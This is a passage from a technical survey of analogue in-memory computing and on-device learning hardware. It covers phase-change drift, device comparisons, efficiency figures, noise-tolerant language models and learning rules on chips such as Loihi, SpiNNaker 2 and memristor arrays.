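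More precise ADCs take more area and energy, and how much that matters depends on how many devices share each conversion. Nadalini and colleagues' chip uses about 0.11 picojoules per MAC when it handles one input vector at a time, or 54 picojoules for a column of 512 devices, including the conversion. An ADC that used 50 picojoules more per conversion would nearly double the energy per MAC. Taller columns spread each conversion over more MACs, but their currents vary over a wider range, so an ADC with the same number of bits measures them more coarsely. Giving each column its own range would help, but the extra circuits take up about as much area as the ADC itself, so many designs use a single range for the whole array.

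Writing the weights introduces another error. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* explains how phase-change memory is written. A strong pulse of current melts most of the material, which then cools so fast that part of it becomes a glass that conducts poorly. Further pulses crystallise some of the glass and raise the conductance. A controller can alternate pulses and measurements until the conductance is close to its target, but some programming error always remains. Reading adds noise as well, because the current through a device fluctuates slightly even when the device has not been reprogrammed.

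Wires have resistance, so devices far along a wire get a little less voltage than they should. In the simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, this was a minor problem. In the worst layer, it caused an error of about 4% of the typical output, while one step of a 4-bit ADC was about half the typical output.

Temperature may matter more outside the laboratory, since it changes the conductance of most memory devices. Nadalini and colleagues characterised the digital part of their chip at 25 °C. If a warehouse robot moved from a cold store to a loading bay in summer, the conductances of its memory devices would shift.

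### Drift

The glassy part of a phase-change device slowly settles after programming, and its conductance falls. Engineers describe this drift with a power law,

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀(*t*/*t*₀)^(−*ν*)

where *G*₀ is the conductance at time *t*₀ after programming and *ν* says how fast the device drifts. With *t*₀ = 1 second and *ν* = 0.05, conductance falls to 66% of its starting value after an hour, 57% after a day and 42% after a year. Every tenfold increase in age takes off the same 11%, so most of the damage happens early.

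When this went uncorrected in the spiking network tested in *Experimental Demonstration of Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, the currents reaching the output neurons had dropped so far after 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, that output spikes began to disappear.

After a day, the chip can compensate for drift by multiplying every output by 1/0.57, or about 1.76, but this doesn't fully correct the error because *ν* varies from device to device. A device with *ν* = 0.04 retains 63% of its conductance after a day and one with *ν* = 0.06 retains 51%, so after the correction the first is 12% too strong and the second 11% too weak. The correction also amplifies the read noise.

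Karfakis and Gupta measure the precision of a stored weight in effective bits, the number of bits in an ideal digital weight with the same average error. In their simulation, phase-change weights corrected for average drift have 4.6 effective bits one second after programming, 4.3 after a day and 4.2 after five days. At 4.3 bits, the typical error is about 3% of the largest weight.

### Four kinds of device

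Phase-change memory is one way to build the array. In resistive memory (ReRAM), voltage pulses rearrange atoms in a thin oxide layer, changing how well it conducts. Flash memory traps electrons next to a transistor, and the amount of trapped charge sets how much current the transistor lets through. Capacitor-based arrays store the weights as ordinary bits in SRAM and use the analogue circuit only for adding. Each cell charges a small capacitor according to the product of its input and stored bit, and connecting the capacitors combines the charges.

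The rewrite figures below are typical orders of magnitude, and they vary a great deal with materials and design.

| Device | Precision | Rewrites before wearing out | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | About 4.3 bits after a day (simulated) | Millions to billions | Research chips with a few million weights |
| Resistive | About 4.1 bits after a day (simulated) | Thousands to billions | Research arrays of up to about 100 megabits |
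| Flash | Random error of about 15% of each weight on one 16-chip system | Tens of thousands | Mass-produced for storage, prototypes for analogue computing |
| Capacitors with SRAM | Weights exact, sums limited by the capacitors and ADC | No practical limit | Made in ordinary chip factories |

Wear hardly matters for inference, where a chip's owner may write the weights only once, but it matters for a chip that keeps learning. Capacitors look best in nearly every column, but they depend on weights held in SRAM, which takes up a lot of room and loses its contents when the power goes off. If a model is too large for the SRAM, the chip has to load the weights in portions, which brings back the data movement that the array was meant to avoid.

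### From the array to the whole chip

Papers on these chips usually report efficiency in trillions of operations per joule, counting a MAC as two operations. The table uses a comparison compiled by Nadalini and colleagues. Falcon uses magnetic memory (MRAM), and Diana uses SRAM.

| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MEGATRON, phase-change | 57.5 | Many input vectors in succession |
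| MEGATRON, phase-change | 18.9 | One vector at a time |
| IBM's 64-core chip, phase-change | 9.8 | 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights |
| ReRAM chip from 2026 | 113–170 | 55–90% of inputs are zero |
| Diana | 600 | Weights with only three values |
| Falcon, array alone | 750 | 1-bit inputs and weights |
| Falcon, whole system | 16 | Object detection, with attention in 8-bit numbers |

Falcon's full system is 46 times less efficient than its array alone, partly because the system does some of its work in more precise numbers. Comparisons of single circuits can also overstate the gain for a whole system. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) calculates that a capacitor-based array is about 25 times as efficient as a digital multiplier for 8-bit numbers, at 127.5 trillion operations per joule against 5.1 trillion. That comparison leaves out the rest of the chip, and multipliers account for only a small part of a GPU's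 energy use.

MEGATRON is one of the better-documented recent chips because its makers considered more than the array itself. It holds about 2 million weights, too few for even a small language model, so Nadalini and colleagues modelled a larger version that could hold one layer of SmolLM-135M, or 3.54 million of the model's 135 million weights. Fetching the layer's weights from external memory, at 4 bits per weight and 5 picojoules per bit, would take 71 microjoules per token. Computing with them inside the array would take about 0.4 microjoules at the efficiency measured for single vectors.

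For the whole layer, however, energy per token fell about 10.5-fold, because attention and other operations remain digital. The gain was even smaller for reading a prompt, where the layers with fixed weights ran about 60 times as fast but the whole computation ran only 2.5 times as fast. Both comparisons are with the digital part of the same chip with its weights in external memory, not with a GPU.

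Most analogue designs handle attention digitally because its keys and values change with every token, and analogue arrays are better suited to holding fixed numbers. Nvidia divides work between LPUs and GPUs in a similar way.

MEGATRON's storage density is more impressive than its efficiency. At 1.52 million weights per square millimetre, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 5,300 square millimetres of array, the area of six or seven NorthPole chips instead of 84. The digital circuits and key-value cache would add to that area, but MEGATRON uses an older, 28-nanometre process. Karfakis and Gupta cite studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models that fit on their arrays. No chip in the table is large enough to test this projection on a language model of useful size.

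### Language models with noisy weights

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to such a test, using a cluster of 16 flash-based chips. The chips did the multiplications with fixed weights, and digital hardware did the rest. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights solved 74.8% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test when everything was digital, but only 51.2% in the hybrid set-up.

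Mathematics is a hard case because a language model builds each token on the ones before it, so one wrong digit can spoil the rest of the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model of about the same size, which starts from a text full of gaps and fills them over many rounds, beginning with the words it predicts with most confidence. Its score fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. To check the explanation, they made a small diffusion model commit to a word early or late. When it committed in the first round, 83.5% of the following text differed from the noise-free version, compared with 26.5% when it waited eight rounds.

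More rounds make LLaDA more robust to noise but use more energy. With 64 rounds it used 0.41 joules per answer and lost 40% of its score to noise, and with 512 rounds it used 3.15 joules and lost 4%. These energy figures are probably incomplete. At 256 rounds, it used 1.59 joules over 2.81 seconds, an average of 0.57 watts, which is hardly enough to power 16 chips, their boards and the host computer. Feng and colleagues give no matching figure for a GPU, so the experiment doesn't show how much energy the chips save.

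The usual remedy is to train the network to tolerate noise. During training, the software adds random errors to the weights and rounds inputs and outputs as the converters would. Backpropagation then moves the weights towards values where small errors have little effect on the output. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues used this approach in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020) to transfer image networks to phase-change memory with no appreciable loss of accuracy. Training with noise can be brief. In *CiMBA* (2025), a network that reads DNA sequences made 29 ordinary passes through its training data, then five with simulated errors.

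For language models, this takes a lot of computation. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) adapted two models, one with 1 billion weights and one with about 4 billion, and according to Karfakis and Gupta the training took billions of tokens. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) uses less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small adapter. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead focuses the training on attention, which noise can direct to the wrong words.

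Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the numbers are laid out on the array. A few large outputs normally force the ADC to cover a wide range with coarse steps. They program the array so that its outputs come out mixed in groups, through a pattern of additions and subtractions, and a digital circuit reverses the mixing after conversion. With a group of four, outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 become four values of size 4, so the ADC's range can be half as wide and its steps twice as fine. Similar mixing on the input side spreads out large weights, which otherwise squeeze all the others into a small part of the conductance range. They also subtract each input's average value and handle that fixed part digitally. These steps add less than 1% to the number of operations.

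The table shows how the errors combine in an image network, ViT-B/16. The network scores 84.5% in exact arithmetic, and the table gives its accuracy on simulated phase-change arrays one day after programming.

| ADC precision | Unmodified network | With mixing and centring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| 6 bits | 44.1% | 82.2% |
| 8 bits | 44.4% | 82.5% |

Raising the converter's resolution from 6 to 8 bits barely improves the unmodified network's accuracy, so at 6 bits the memory devices already cause nearly all the loss. At 4 bits, the converter severely reduces the accuracy that remains.

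The next table compares results for language models. All the tests except GSM8K use four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Remedy | Test | Digital | Analogue | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | None | GSM8K | 74.8% | 51.2% | Flash, partly measured |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | Diffusion, 256 rounds | GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.8% | Flash, partly measured |
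| Phi-3-mini, about 4 billion | Noisy training | Four tests | 82.1% | 79.7% | Phase-change, simulated |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Noisy training | Four tests | 50.2% | 45.5% | Phase-change, simulated |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Adapter | HellaSwag | 78.9% | 76.2% | Phase-change, simulated without drift |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | None | Four tests | 74.4% | 27.0% | ReRAM, simulated after a day |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Mixing and centring | Four tests | 74.4% | 72.2% | ReRAM, simulated after a day |

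With a remedy, the larger models lose two or three percentage points on multiple-choice tests, which many users would accept for a large saving in energy. But most of these results are simulations and depend on the assumed noise. The adapted Llama 3.1 drops from 76.2% to 67.7% when the simulated noise rises to 6.7%, the level at which it was trained. Noise also does less damage on multiple-choice tests than on long answers, because the model makes only one decision per question and an early error can't affect later steps. Phi-4 loses 2 points on these tests but might lose much more on GSM8K.

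### What the Peking University chip did

*PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) announced Peking University's phase-change chip, which uses drift for part of the calculation. Chik reported that the chip was 50 to 478 times as fast as an A100. Both accounts are based on a paper in *Science*, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), which makes a much narrower claim than the headlines do.

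The speed claim applies only to reconstructing a brain's surface from a scan. The program starts with a simple closed surface and deforms it in many small steps until it fits. At each step, a small neural network calculates how the surface should move, and a solver sets how far it can move without exceeding a chosen error. A GPU finds the right step size by repeated trial and error. In the chip described in *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026), the conductance of a phase-change device represents the step size, and drift in that conductance adjusts it. Other devices store the network's weights in 16 levels.

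Maier's figures suggest that the headline 478-fold speed-up comes from the least accurate reconstruction, and the 50-fold one from the most accurate. With an error tolerance of 10⁻¹, the chip takes 3.8 milliseconds and the GPU 1.8 seconds, a ratio of about 474. With the strictest tolerance, 10⁻⁷, the chip takes 426 milliseconds and the GPU 21 seconds, a ratio of about 50. The "less than half a second" in Chik's report corresponds to the 50-fold speed-up.

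The *Science* paper obtained both ratios by combining hardware measurements with simulations. The network's weight matrices are tiny, at most 128 by 128, which leaves most of an A100 idle. A 50-fold speed-up on an accurate reconstruction would still be very useful to a surgeon who needs the result during an operation, but it doesn't show how fast or efficiently the chip would run a chatbot. The paper's power figure, 12 to 25 times less, compares the chip with other specialised chips for the same kind of calculation, not with the GPU.

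### Decisions near a threshold

Average accuracy does not show how noise affects individual decisions. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes when the first output in the 2 × 2 example exceeds 0.65. The correct output is 0.7, so the robot should brake. But on a chip where the weight 0.5 came out as 0.48 and −0.3 came out as −0.32, the output is 0.64 and the robot does not brake.

How often this happens depends on the margin, the distance between the correct output and the threshold. If every weight has an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, the output has a standard deviation of

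*σ*√(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)

With *σ* = 0.03, about the precision of phase-change memory after a day, this comes to 0.067. The margin is 0.05, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about 23% of chips would fail to brake. If the robot had used the second output, 1.2, with the same threshold, the margin would have been more than eight standard deviations and practically every chip would have braked. Real networks have millions of weights, and many of their errors cancel out, but some inputs will always fall close to a decision boundary.

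A single chip's decision on the same input can also change over time. Suppose its weights are exact at first, but the device storing the weight 0.5 drifts with *ν* = 0.055 instead of the average 0.05. Five days later, after correction for average drift, that weight is 0.47, the output is 0.64 and the robot no longer brakes for the same picture. Read noise can change a very close decision from one moment to the next, which makes it difficult to replay a decision exactly.

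In a language model, the margin is the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up. Feng and colleagues call a choice "flip-prone" when its margin is close to zero. If one token changes, everything after it may change too, so two chips running the same model can give different answers to the same question even when neither is defective.

The remedies for noise reduce these differences. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, an unmodified image network on phase-change memory scored 61.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs with different random errors. Mixing and centring raised the average to 73.7% and cut the standard deviation to 0.1 points. But two chips that both score 73.7% may still get different pictures wrong. Rounding the weights to 4 bits on a digital chip also alters the original network, but it alters every copy identically, so a manufacturer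 can test one robot's answer to a picture and expect the same answer from the rest of the fleet.

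## Learning on the device

Unlike a network with fixed weights, a chip that learns on site can adjust when a warehouse installs new lamps or starts shipping a new kind of box. Several neuromorphic chips have learned on site in experiments, and one used a seventieth of the energy that an ordinary small processor needed for the same method. But the networks were tiny by current standards, and often only the last layer learned. Ordinary processors can also learn on the device.

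### Why backpropagation suits small chips badly

In backpropagation, each weight changes in proportion to the error at its receiving unit multiplied by the output of its sending unit. The chip must therefore store each unit's output until the error has travelled back from the final layer. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a training step needs roughly three times as much as inference.

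Storage is often a bigger problem than arithmetic, especially in spiking networks, where each unit's state depends on its earlier states. Exact training normally works backward through time steps as well as layers, so the chip must store every unit's state at every step. For 1,000 units and 1,000 steps, that is a million numbers, or 4 megabytes at 32 bits each. A core on SpiNNaker 2 has only 128 kilobytes for its program and data (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*).

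Sending the errors back is also difficult. Connections on neuromorphic chips usually carry signals in only one direction, as Renner, Sheldon and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware*. Errors therefore need a second set of connections, whose weights should match those of the first. Spikes add a mathematical difficulty because a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. A small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, so backpropagation cannot determine which way to adjust the weight. A common remedy is to treat the jump as a gentle slope during training.

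*Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* describes a further problem called locking, in which no weight can change until the signal has passed through the whole network and the error has come back. A GPU avoids sitting idle by processing a large batch at every layer, but a robot that learns from its own camera has only one new picture at a time.

### Learning from local signals

Local rules avoid the backward pass by using only what is available at the connection. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which the first section described in words. If the two neurons fire *d* milliseconds apart, a common form is

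Δ*w* = +*A*e^(−*d*/*τ*) if the sending neuron fires first

Δ*w* = −*A*e^(−*d*/*τ*) if the receiving neuron fires first

With *A* = 0.01, *τ* = 20 and a gap of 10 milliseconds, the weight rises or falls by about 0.006. *Spiking Neural Networks in Imaging*, a review, finds that spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) and its variants are the most common form of on-chip learning. STDP needs no labels, but it only learns which signals tend to occur together, so it cannot teach a warehouse robot that it should have braked.

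Three-factor rules add a signal that says whether the result was good. The connection does not apply the change at once but stores it as a trace *e*, which fades over time. When a signal *M* arrives, the weight changes by

Δ*w* = *ηMe*

where *η* sets the speed of learning. Suppose STDP leaves a trace of 0.006, which fades with a time constant of one second, and *η* is 1. If a reward of +1 arrives half a second later, the trace has shrunk to 0.0036 and the weight rises by that amount. A penalty of −1 would lower it by the same amount. The robot can thus learn from a result that comes after the action. However, a single reward broadcast to all connections does not indicate which of them deserve the credit.

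E-prop, a rule from 2020, gives each unit its own learning signal. For a simple spiking unit,

*e*(*t*) = *h*(*t*)*x*(*t*)

Δ*w* = −*η* Σ *L*(*t*)*e*(*t*)

Here *x* is a fading count of the sender's recent spikes. *h* is largest when the receiving unit is close to its threshold, where a small change to the weight could make it fire. *L* is the receiving unit's share of the current output error, sent to it directly from the output.

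E-prop needs at most about one trace per connection, however long the input lasts. If 1,000 units all connect to each other, e-prop needs about a million traces, no fewer than the states in the example above. But an input ten times as long would need ten times as much storage with backpropagation and no more with e-prop. E-prop is less accurate because it ignores the later effects of a spike through other units. Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* that the lack of a backward pass through the layers may affect how well e-prop scales.

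### Backpropagation on the first Loihi

Renner's group ran backpropagation entirely on Intel's first Loihi chip, without using a conventional computer. They released the work as a preprint in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2024. A single spike circulates through a ring of 12 neurons, and each neuron activates the layers needed at that step. The first three steps carry the image forward through the network. Later steps carry the error back through reversed copies of the weights.

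The rule at each connection is

Δ*w* = 2(2*r* − 1)*xy*

where *x* and *y* are 1 if the sending and receiving neurons fire and 0 if they do not. The broadcast signal *r* is 1 in the two steps that strengthen weights and 0 in the others. If both neurons fire, the weight therefore rises or falls by 2, and otherwise it stays the same. The chip was running a three-factor rule, and the ring's timing turned it into backpropagation by bringing the right activity and the right error together.

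The network reached 95.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training took 0.653 millijoules and 1.48 milliseconds per image. Renner and colleagues went through the 60,000 training images 60 times, which comes to about 2.4 kilojoules and an hour and a half. They report that the chip used about a hundredth of the power of a GPU when both worked with small batches. Software versions of similar networks reach 98.5%, usually with more or larger layers.

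Learning took far more energy than inference. A stripped-down network that only classified digits used 0.0025 millijoules per picture above the chip's idle consumption, compared with 0.592 for the learning version. More specialised chips can learn with much less energy. Renner and colleagues list one from 2019 that reached 98.1% accuracy on the same digits with 0.00025 millijoules per picture, less than a thousandth of what Loihi used.

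### New objects on Loihi 2

*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* tests a case closer to how a robot would learn in a warehouse than going through the same pictures 60 times. The chip processes each video frame once, predicting what it shows and learning from the correct answer before moving to the next. A fixed image network first turns each frame into 1,280 numbers. Loihi 2 compares these with stored examples called prototypes and uses the closest one to give its answer.

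Only the winning prototype learns. Its weights change by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *α*(*rx*ᵢ − *yw*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the input, *y* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ measures how well the prototype matches it, *α* is the learning rate, and *r* is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second term keeps the prototype's length close to 1. Without it, the chip would have to gather all the weights after every update and rescale them.

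For example, suppose a prototype with weights 0.8 and 0.6 receives an input of 0.6 and 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. The match is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the answer was correct, the first weight changes by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.96 × 0.8) ≈ −0.017.

| | First weight | Second weight | Length | Match with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.800 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| After a correct answer | 0.783 | 0.622 | 1.000 | 0.968 |
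| After a wrong answer | 0.663 | 0.462 | 0.808 | 0.768 |

A correct answer turns the prototype slightly towards the input, while a wrong one mainly shortens it, weakening its response until later correct answers restore its length.

The chip runs a simpler version that writes each prototype once and never adjusts it. This is equivalent to starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1, which makes the weights a copy of the input. If the chip gets a frame wrong, it stores a new prototype. The fully adaptive version needs about half as many prototypes but so far runs only in simulation.

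The test used videos of 40 kinds of object, with 25 rounds of learning. The table compares Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano.

| Method | Hardware | Accuracy | Milliseconds per frame | Millijoules per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, spiking version | Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Prototypes, ordinary version | Jetson, main processor | 93.0% | 0.54 | 3.52 |
| Prototypes, ordinary version | Jetson, GPU | 93.0% | 1.39 | 9.15 |
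| Average of each class | Jetson, main processor | 84.5% | 0.73 | 4.84 |
| Replay of stored examples | Jetson, GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 | 17.04 |
| Averages plus correlations between features | Jetson, GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 | 20.17 |

The paper's headline result is that Loihi 2 uses 341 times less energy than replay on the GPU, the conventional method closest to it in accuracy. The 70-fold saving over the Jetson's main processor is a better measure of the hardware, because both run nearly the same method. Loihi 2 performs more arithmetic per frame than the Jetson does for that method, but it draws much less power and avoids the overhead of launching each small task. A GPU is least efficient in this setting because it has only one frame to process at a time.

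The saving is smaller when the image network's energy is included. Excluding idle power, an 8-bit version of the network uses 6.7 millijoules per frame on the Jetson, and learning the prototypes adds 1.15 millijoules on the Jetson's GPU, 0.41 on its main processor or 0.01 on Loihi 2. Moving the learning step to Loihi 2 would save about 15% of the combined energy compared with the GPU and about 6% compared with the main processor. A large saving would also require a far more efficient image network.

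### Slow but frugal learning on SpiNNaker 2

Because SpiNNaker 2 simulates its neurons in software, programmers can try almost any learning rule on it. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* reported training a network on a prototype with the e-prop learning rule, one example at a time. Scholze's team later moved this program to the finished chip and trained a network to recognise spoken keywords. Training took 500 hours and used 52 kilojoules, while an Nvidia V100 GPU processing 100 examples at once took about 2 hours and used 419 kilojoules.

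The eightfold saving depends on how the idle power is divided. The network used only 12 of the chip's 152 cores, so Scholze and colleagues counted only 7.9% of the chip's idle power, and they counted 27% of the GPU's. With all the idle power included, SpiNNaker 2 used about 525 kilojoules and the V100 about 646. Keeping the other cores busy would be the fairest way to achieve the larger saving. Scholze's group also expects that storing the training data in the chip's own DRAM would speed up training considerably, since a host computer currently has to send it.

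Béna and colleagues ran a different method, EventProp, on the same chip. Wunderlich and Pehle (2021) showed in *Event-based backpropagation can compute exact gradients for spiking neural networks* that backpropagation needs to send errors back only at the moments when units fired. This keeps the backward pass as sparse as the forward one, and the method does not have to approximate the jump at the threshold with a slope.

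The test was a toy problem in which a network with 120 hidden units learned to tell apart the regions of a yin-yang symbol. One training step took 61 milliseconds at 0.45 watts, or 27 millijoules. An RTX 4070 GPU took 6.6 milliseconds at 13.5 watts, or 89 millijoules. Béna and colleagues treat this threefold saving as provisional, because they did not test a small embedded GPU and other programs were running on the RTX 4070's computer. The network's 960 weights are far too few to make full use of a large GPU.

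### Learning in memristors

In analogue arrays, often called memristor arrays, the usual cycle of pulses and measurements is acceptable for writing a weight once but inefficient for thousands of small updates. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, therefore did not try to set exact values. Each update is a single weak pulse that lowers a device's conductance by a small, somewhat random amount. Because a weight is the difference between the conductances of two devices, lowering one reduces the weight and lowering the other raises it.

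They also avoided the backward pass with methods based on Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm. In the original version, each layer learns to respond strongly to a picture paired with the right label and weakly to the same picture paired with a wrong one. A simpler version divides each layer's units into groups, one for each class, and adjusts each group's activity according to whether its class is correct. Both versions need only forward passes and signals from within the layer.

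The task was to distinguish brown bears, sloth bears, polar bears and giant pandas. An ordinary network extracted the features, and two layers stored on up to 8,064 devices learned to classify them. The simpler method reached 89.6% accuracy, Forward-Forward 89.5% and backpropagation on the same devices 90.0%, while conventional software reached 93.8%. The devices stored and changed the weights, but a computer did the multiplications to save time. When the chip also did the multiplications, a single-layer network averaged 69.5%, compared with 93.3% in software.

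Renaudineau and colleagues calculate that learning would need only 46% more energy than inference. This is a projection for a complete chip, in which all the pulses of a training run would use 6 microjoules and the multiplications 13. In the experiment, the pulses used 251 microjoules, and reading the devices with the laboratory equipment would have used 21,000. The low energy use for writing is credible, since a pulse on their newer devices used 0.84 picojoules, compared with 387 for the usual write-and-check procedure. The total for a complete chip is much less certain.

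*Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a single chip that contains the memristor arrays and all the supporting circuits. The review *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* reports that learning on this chip raised its accuracy on handwritten digits from 8.4% to 92.3%, using 35 times less energy than a system based on a digital accelerator. Renaudineau and colleagues point out that only the second of the chip's two layers learned.

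Backpropagation can also run in such hardware. In *Hardware implementation of backpropagation using progressive gradient descent*, van Doremaele, Stevens and colleagues (2024) update one layer at a time so that the circuit does not have to store all the intermediate results. So far they have shown this method with six devices on XOR, a task with four possible inputs.

### Training with a computer in the loop

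BrainScaleS-2, a part-analogue chip from Heidelberg, can change its own weights, but much of the research on training it accurately uses an outside computer. The chip runs the network and sends its spikes to the computer, which calculates new weights by backpropagation and writes them to the chip. Because the computer calculates errors from the chip's actual activity, training also compensates for irregularities in the analogue circuits.

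*Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) reports that this method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits on the first-generation BrainScaleS, compared with 97% for an equivalent network in software. Göltz (2026), in *Spiking Matters*, derives exact equations for when a unit fires, so the computer needs only the spike times, not a full record of the analogue voltages. Renner's list includes an earlier result from BrainScaleS-2, 96.9% on the digits with 0.0084 millijoules per picture. The energy figure covers only inference.

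For a device in the field, this counts as learning on the device only if the device includes the computer. The computer could be a small processor on the same circuit board, but the comparison would then need to include its energy use.

### How far this is from large models

The table shows how many weights learned in each experiment. Most of the numbers follow from the sizes of the layers.

| Experiment | Weights that learned | Done outside the chip |
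|---|---|---|
| Digits on Loihi | 164,000, plus copies | Nothing, once training began |
| Objects on Loihi 2 | Up to 384,000 | Image network, checking the answers |
| Yin-yang on SpiNNaker 2 | 960 | Loading the data |
| Bears on memristors | About 4,000 | Image network, multiplications, calculating the updates |

A language model with 8 billion weights has more than 20,000 times as many as the largest of these networks. The chip's memory only partly explains why the networks are so small. The first Loihi could hold 130 million connections, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). But the learning methods need extra structure, such as the reversed copies in Renner's network. On Loihi 2, every prototype must be able to silence every other one, so ten times as many prototypes need a hundred times as many of these connections. *Online Continual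 Learning on Intel Loihi 2* proposes routing them through a central neuron to avoid this growth.

Analogue chips are smaller still. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes a planned machine of 24 chips with 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapse circuits in total. Nobody has yet shown that these local rules can train a deep language model well on any hardware.

Olin-Ammentorp counts learning in place among several areas where engineers could still gain from copying the brain, and estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights takes about 22 megawatt-hours, as much energy as a person uses in 25 years at 100 watts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a developer can train the model once and copy it to millions of users, while every person has to learn separately. A fleet of robots that each learned alone would lose part of that advantage.

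### What goes wrong in the field

A network that learns new things tends to overwrite old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The Loihi 2 experiment measured it as the drop from a class's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all classes. An ordinary network that kept training lost 65 percentage points, compared with 13 for the spiking prototypes and 11 for the ordinary prototypes. Storing new examples separately protects the old ones but uses up space. The chip had room for 300 prototypes, so a robot that runs for years would eventually have to merge or delete some.

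Few deployed devices are given correct answers to learn from. In the Loihi 2 test, a computer supplied the correct answer for every frame. A warehouse robot learning to recognise boxes might get the answers itself, by looking at each box and then scanning its barcode. Braking is harder to learn, because the robot only rarely finds out that it should have braked. Béna and colleagues note that EventProp can learn from rewards instead of labels, but a reward can be misleading. If the robot is rewarded for every trip without a collision, it will learn from each near miss to brake later.

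Wrong labels also cause lasting errors. If someone put the wrong barcode on a box that the Loihi 2 system recognises correctly, the system would treat its answer as an error and store a new prototype under the wrong name. Since the deployed version never adjusts a prototype, this one would remain and cause similar boxes to be mislabelled, and the system would have to store more prototypes to correct the results.

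Memristors can also wear out. In the bear experiment, training took about 1,000 pulses or fewer per device, and four test devices were still working after 1.5 million pulses. That is enough to retrain the network every day for about four years. A device that received a pulse every second would reach 1.5 million in 17 days, though it might well keep working past that point.

A less obvious limit comes sooner, because the weak pulses can only lower a conductance. In the endurance test, Renaudineau and colleagues restored the devices with stronger pulses after every 5,000 weak ones, which at one pulse a second would be every 83 minutes. Restoring a device erases its learned weight, so the chip would need to rewrite the weight from a copy. Their rule helps by skipping small updates, and the trained weights are otherwise stable. One network trained with the simpler forward-only method showed no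 loss of accuracy over two months.

A chip can also learn in one kind of memory and store the result in another. In *Fusion of memristor and digital compute-in-memory processing for energy-efficient edge computing*, Wen, Hung and colleagues combine memristors with digital circuits because limited endurance prevents most memristor designs from training. StorageNewsletter reports that a team led by the French institute CEA-Leti built an 18,432-device chip that combines memristors with ferroelectric capacitors, which are easier to rewrite. The chip learns in the capacitors and copies the weights to the memristors from time to time. The extra memory takes up area, which reduces the density that makes memristors attractive.

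### Learning on ordinary chips

Training only the last layer avoids much of the difficulty with backpropagation. The layer's input and the output error are both available locally, so each weight's update is the product of two numbers and no error has to be sent back through earlier layers. This works on a phone as well as on Loihi 2. The Jetson's main processor used 3.52 millijoules per frame to learn prototypes and was three percentage points more accurate than Loihi 2. A 15-watt-hour phone battery holds enough energy for about 15 million such updates.

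At one update per second, the Jetson would use an average of 3.5 milliwatts for learning and Loihi 2 would use 0.05 milliwatts, excluding idle power. The difference is negligible for a warehouse robot with motors. It could matter for a sensor that must learn continuously for months on a small battery, but such a sensor would not have enough power for the image network on the Jetson either.

Larger models can learn through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Training only the adapter means fewer weights change and updating them takes less memory. But if the adapter sits deep in the model, errors still have to pass back through the frozen layers above it, and the device has to store those layers' intermediate results. On-device adapters are therefore more practical for small models, or for training overnight while a phone is charging.

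In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only the weight changes to a server, which averages them and sends back an improved model. Google began testing this for its Android keyboard in 2017. Unlike devices that learn in isolation, each phone benefits from what the others learned, and the raw text stays on the phone. The devices need an occasional network connection, and the weight changes can still reveal something about the data.

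A device can also store what it learns in ordinary memory without changing its weights. A language model can read notes or examples along with each question, which is called in-context learning. Because its weights stay fixed, the model cannot forget its earlier training, but it has to process the added text or store a cache of it. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* describes this as a poor fit for small devices because the models are so large. A stored list of examples is enough for recognising objects. The deployed Loihi 2 system works much like such a list, since it writes each example once and later looks for the closest match.

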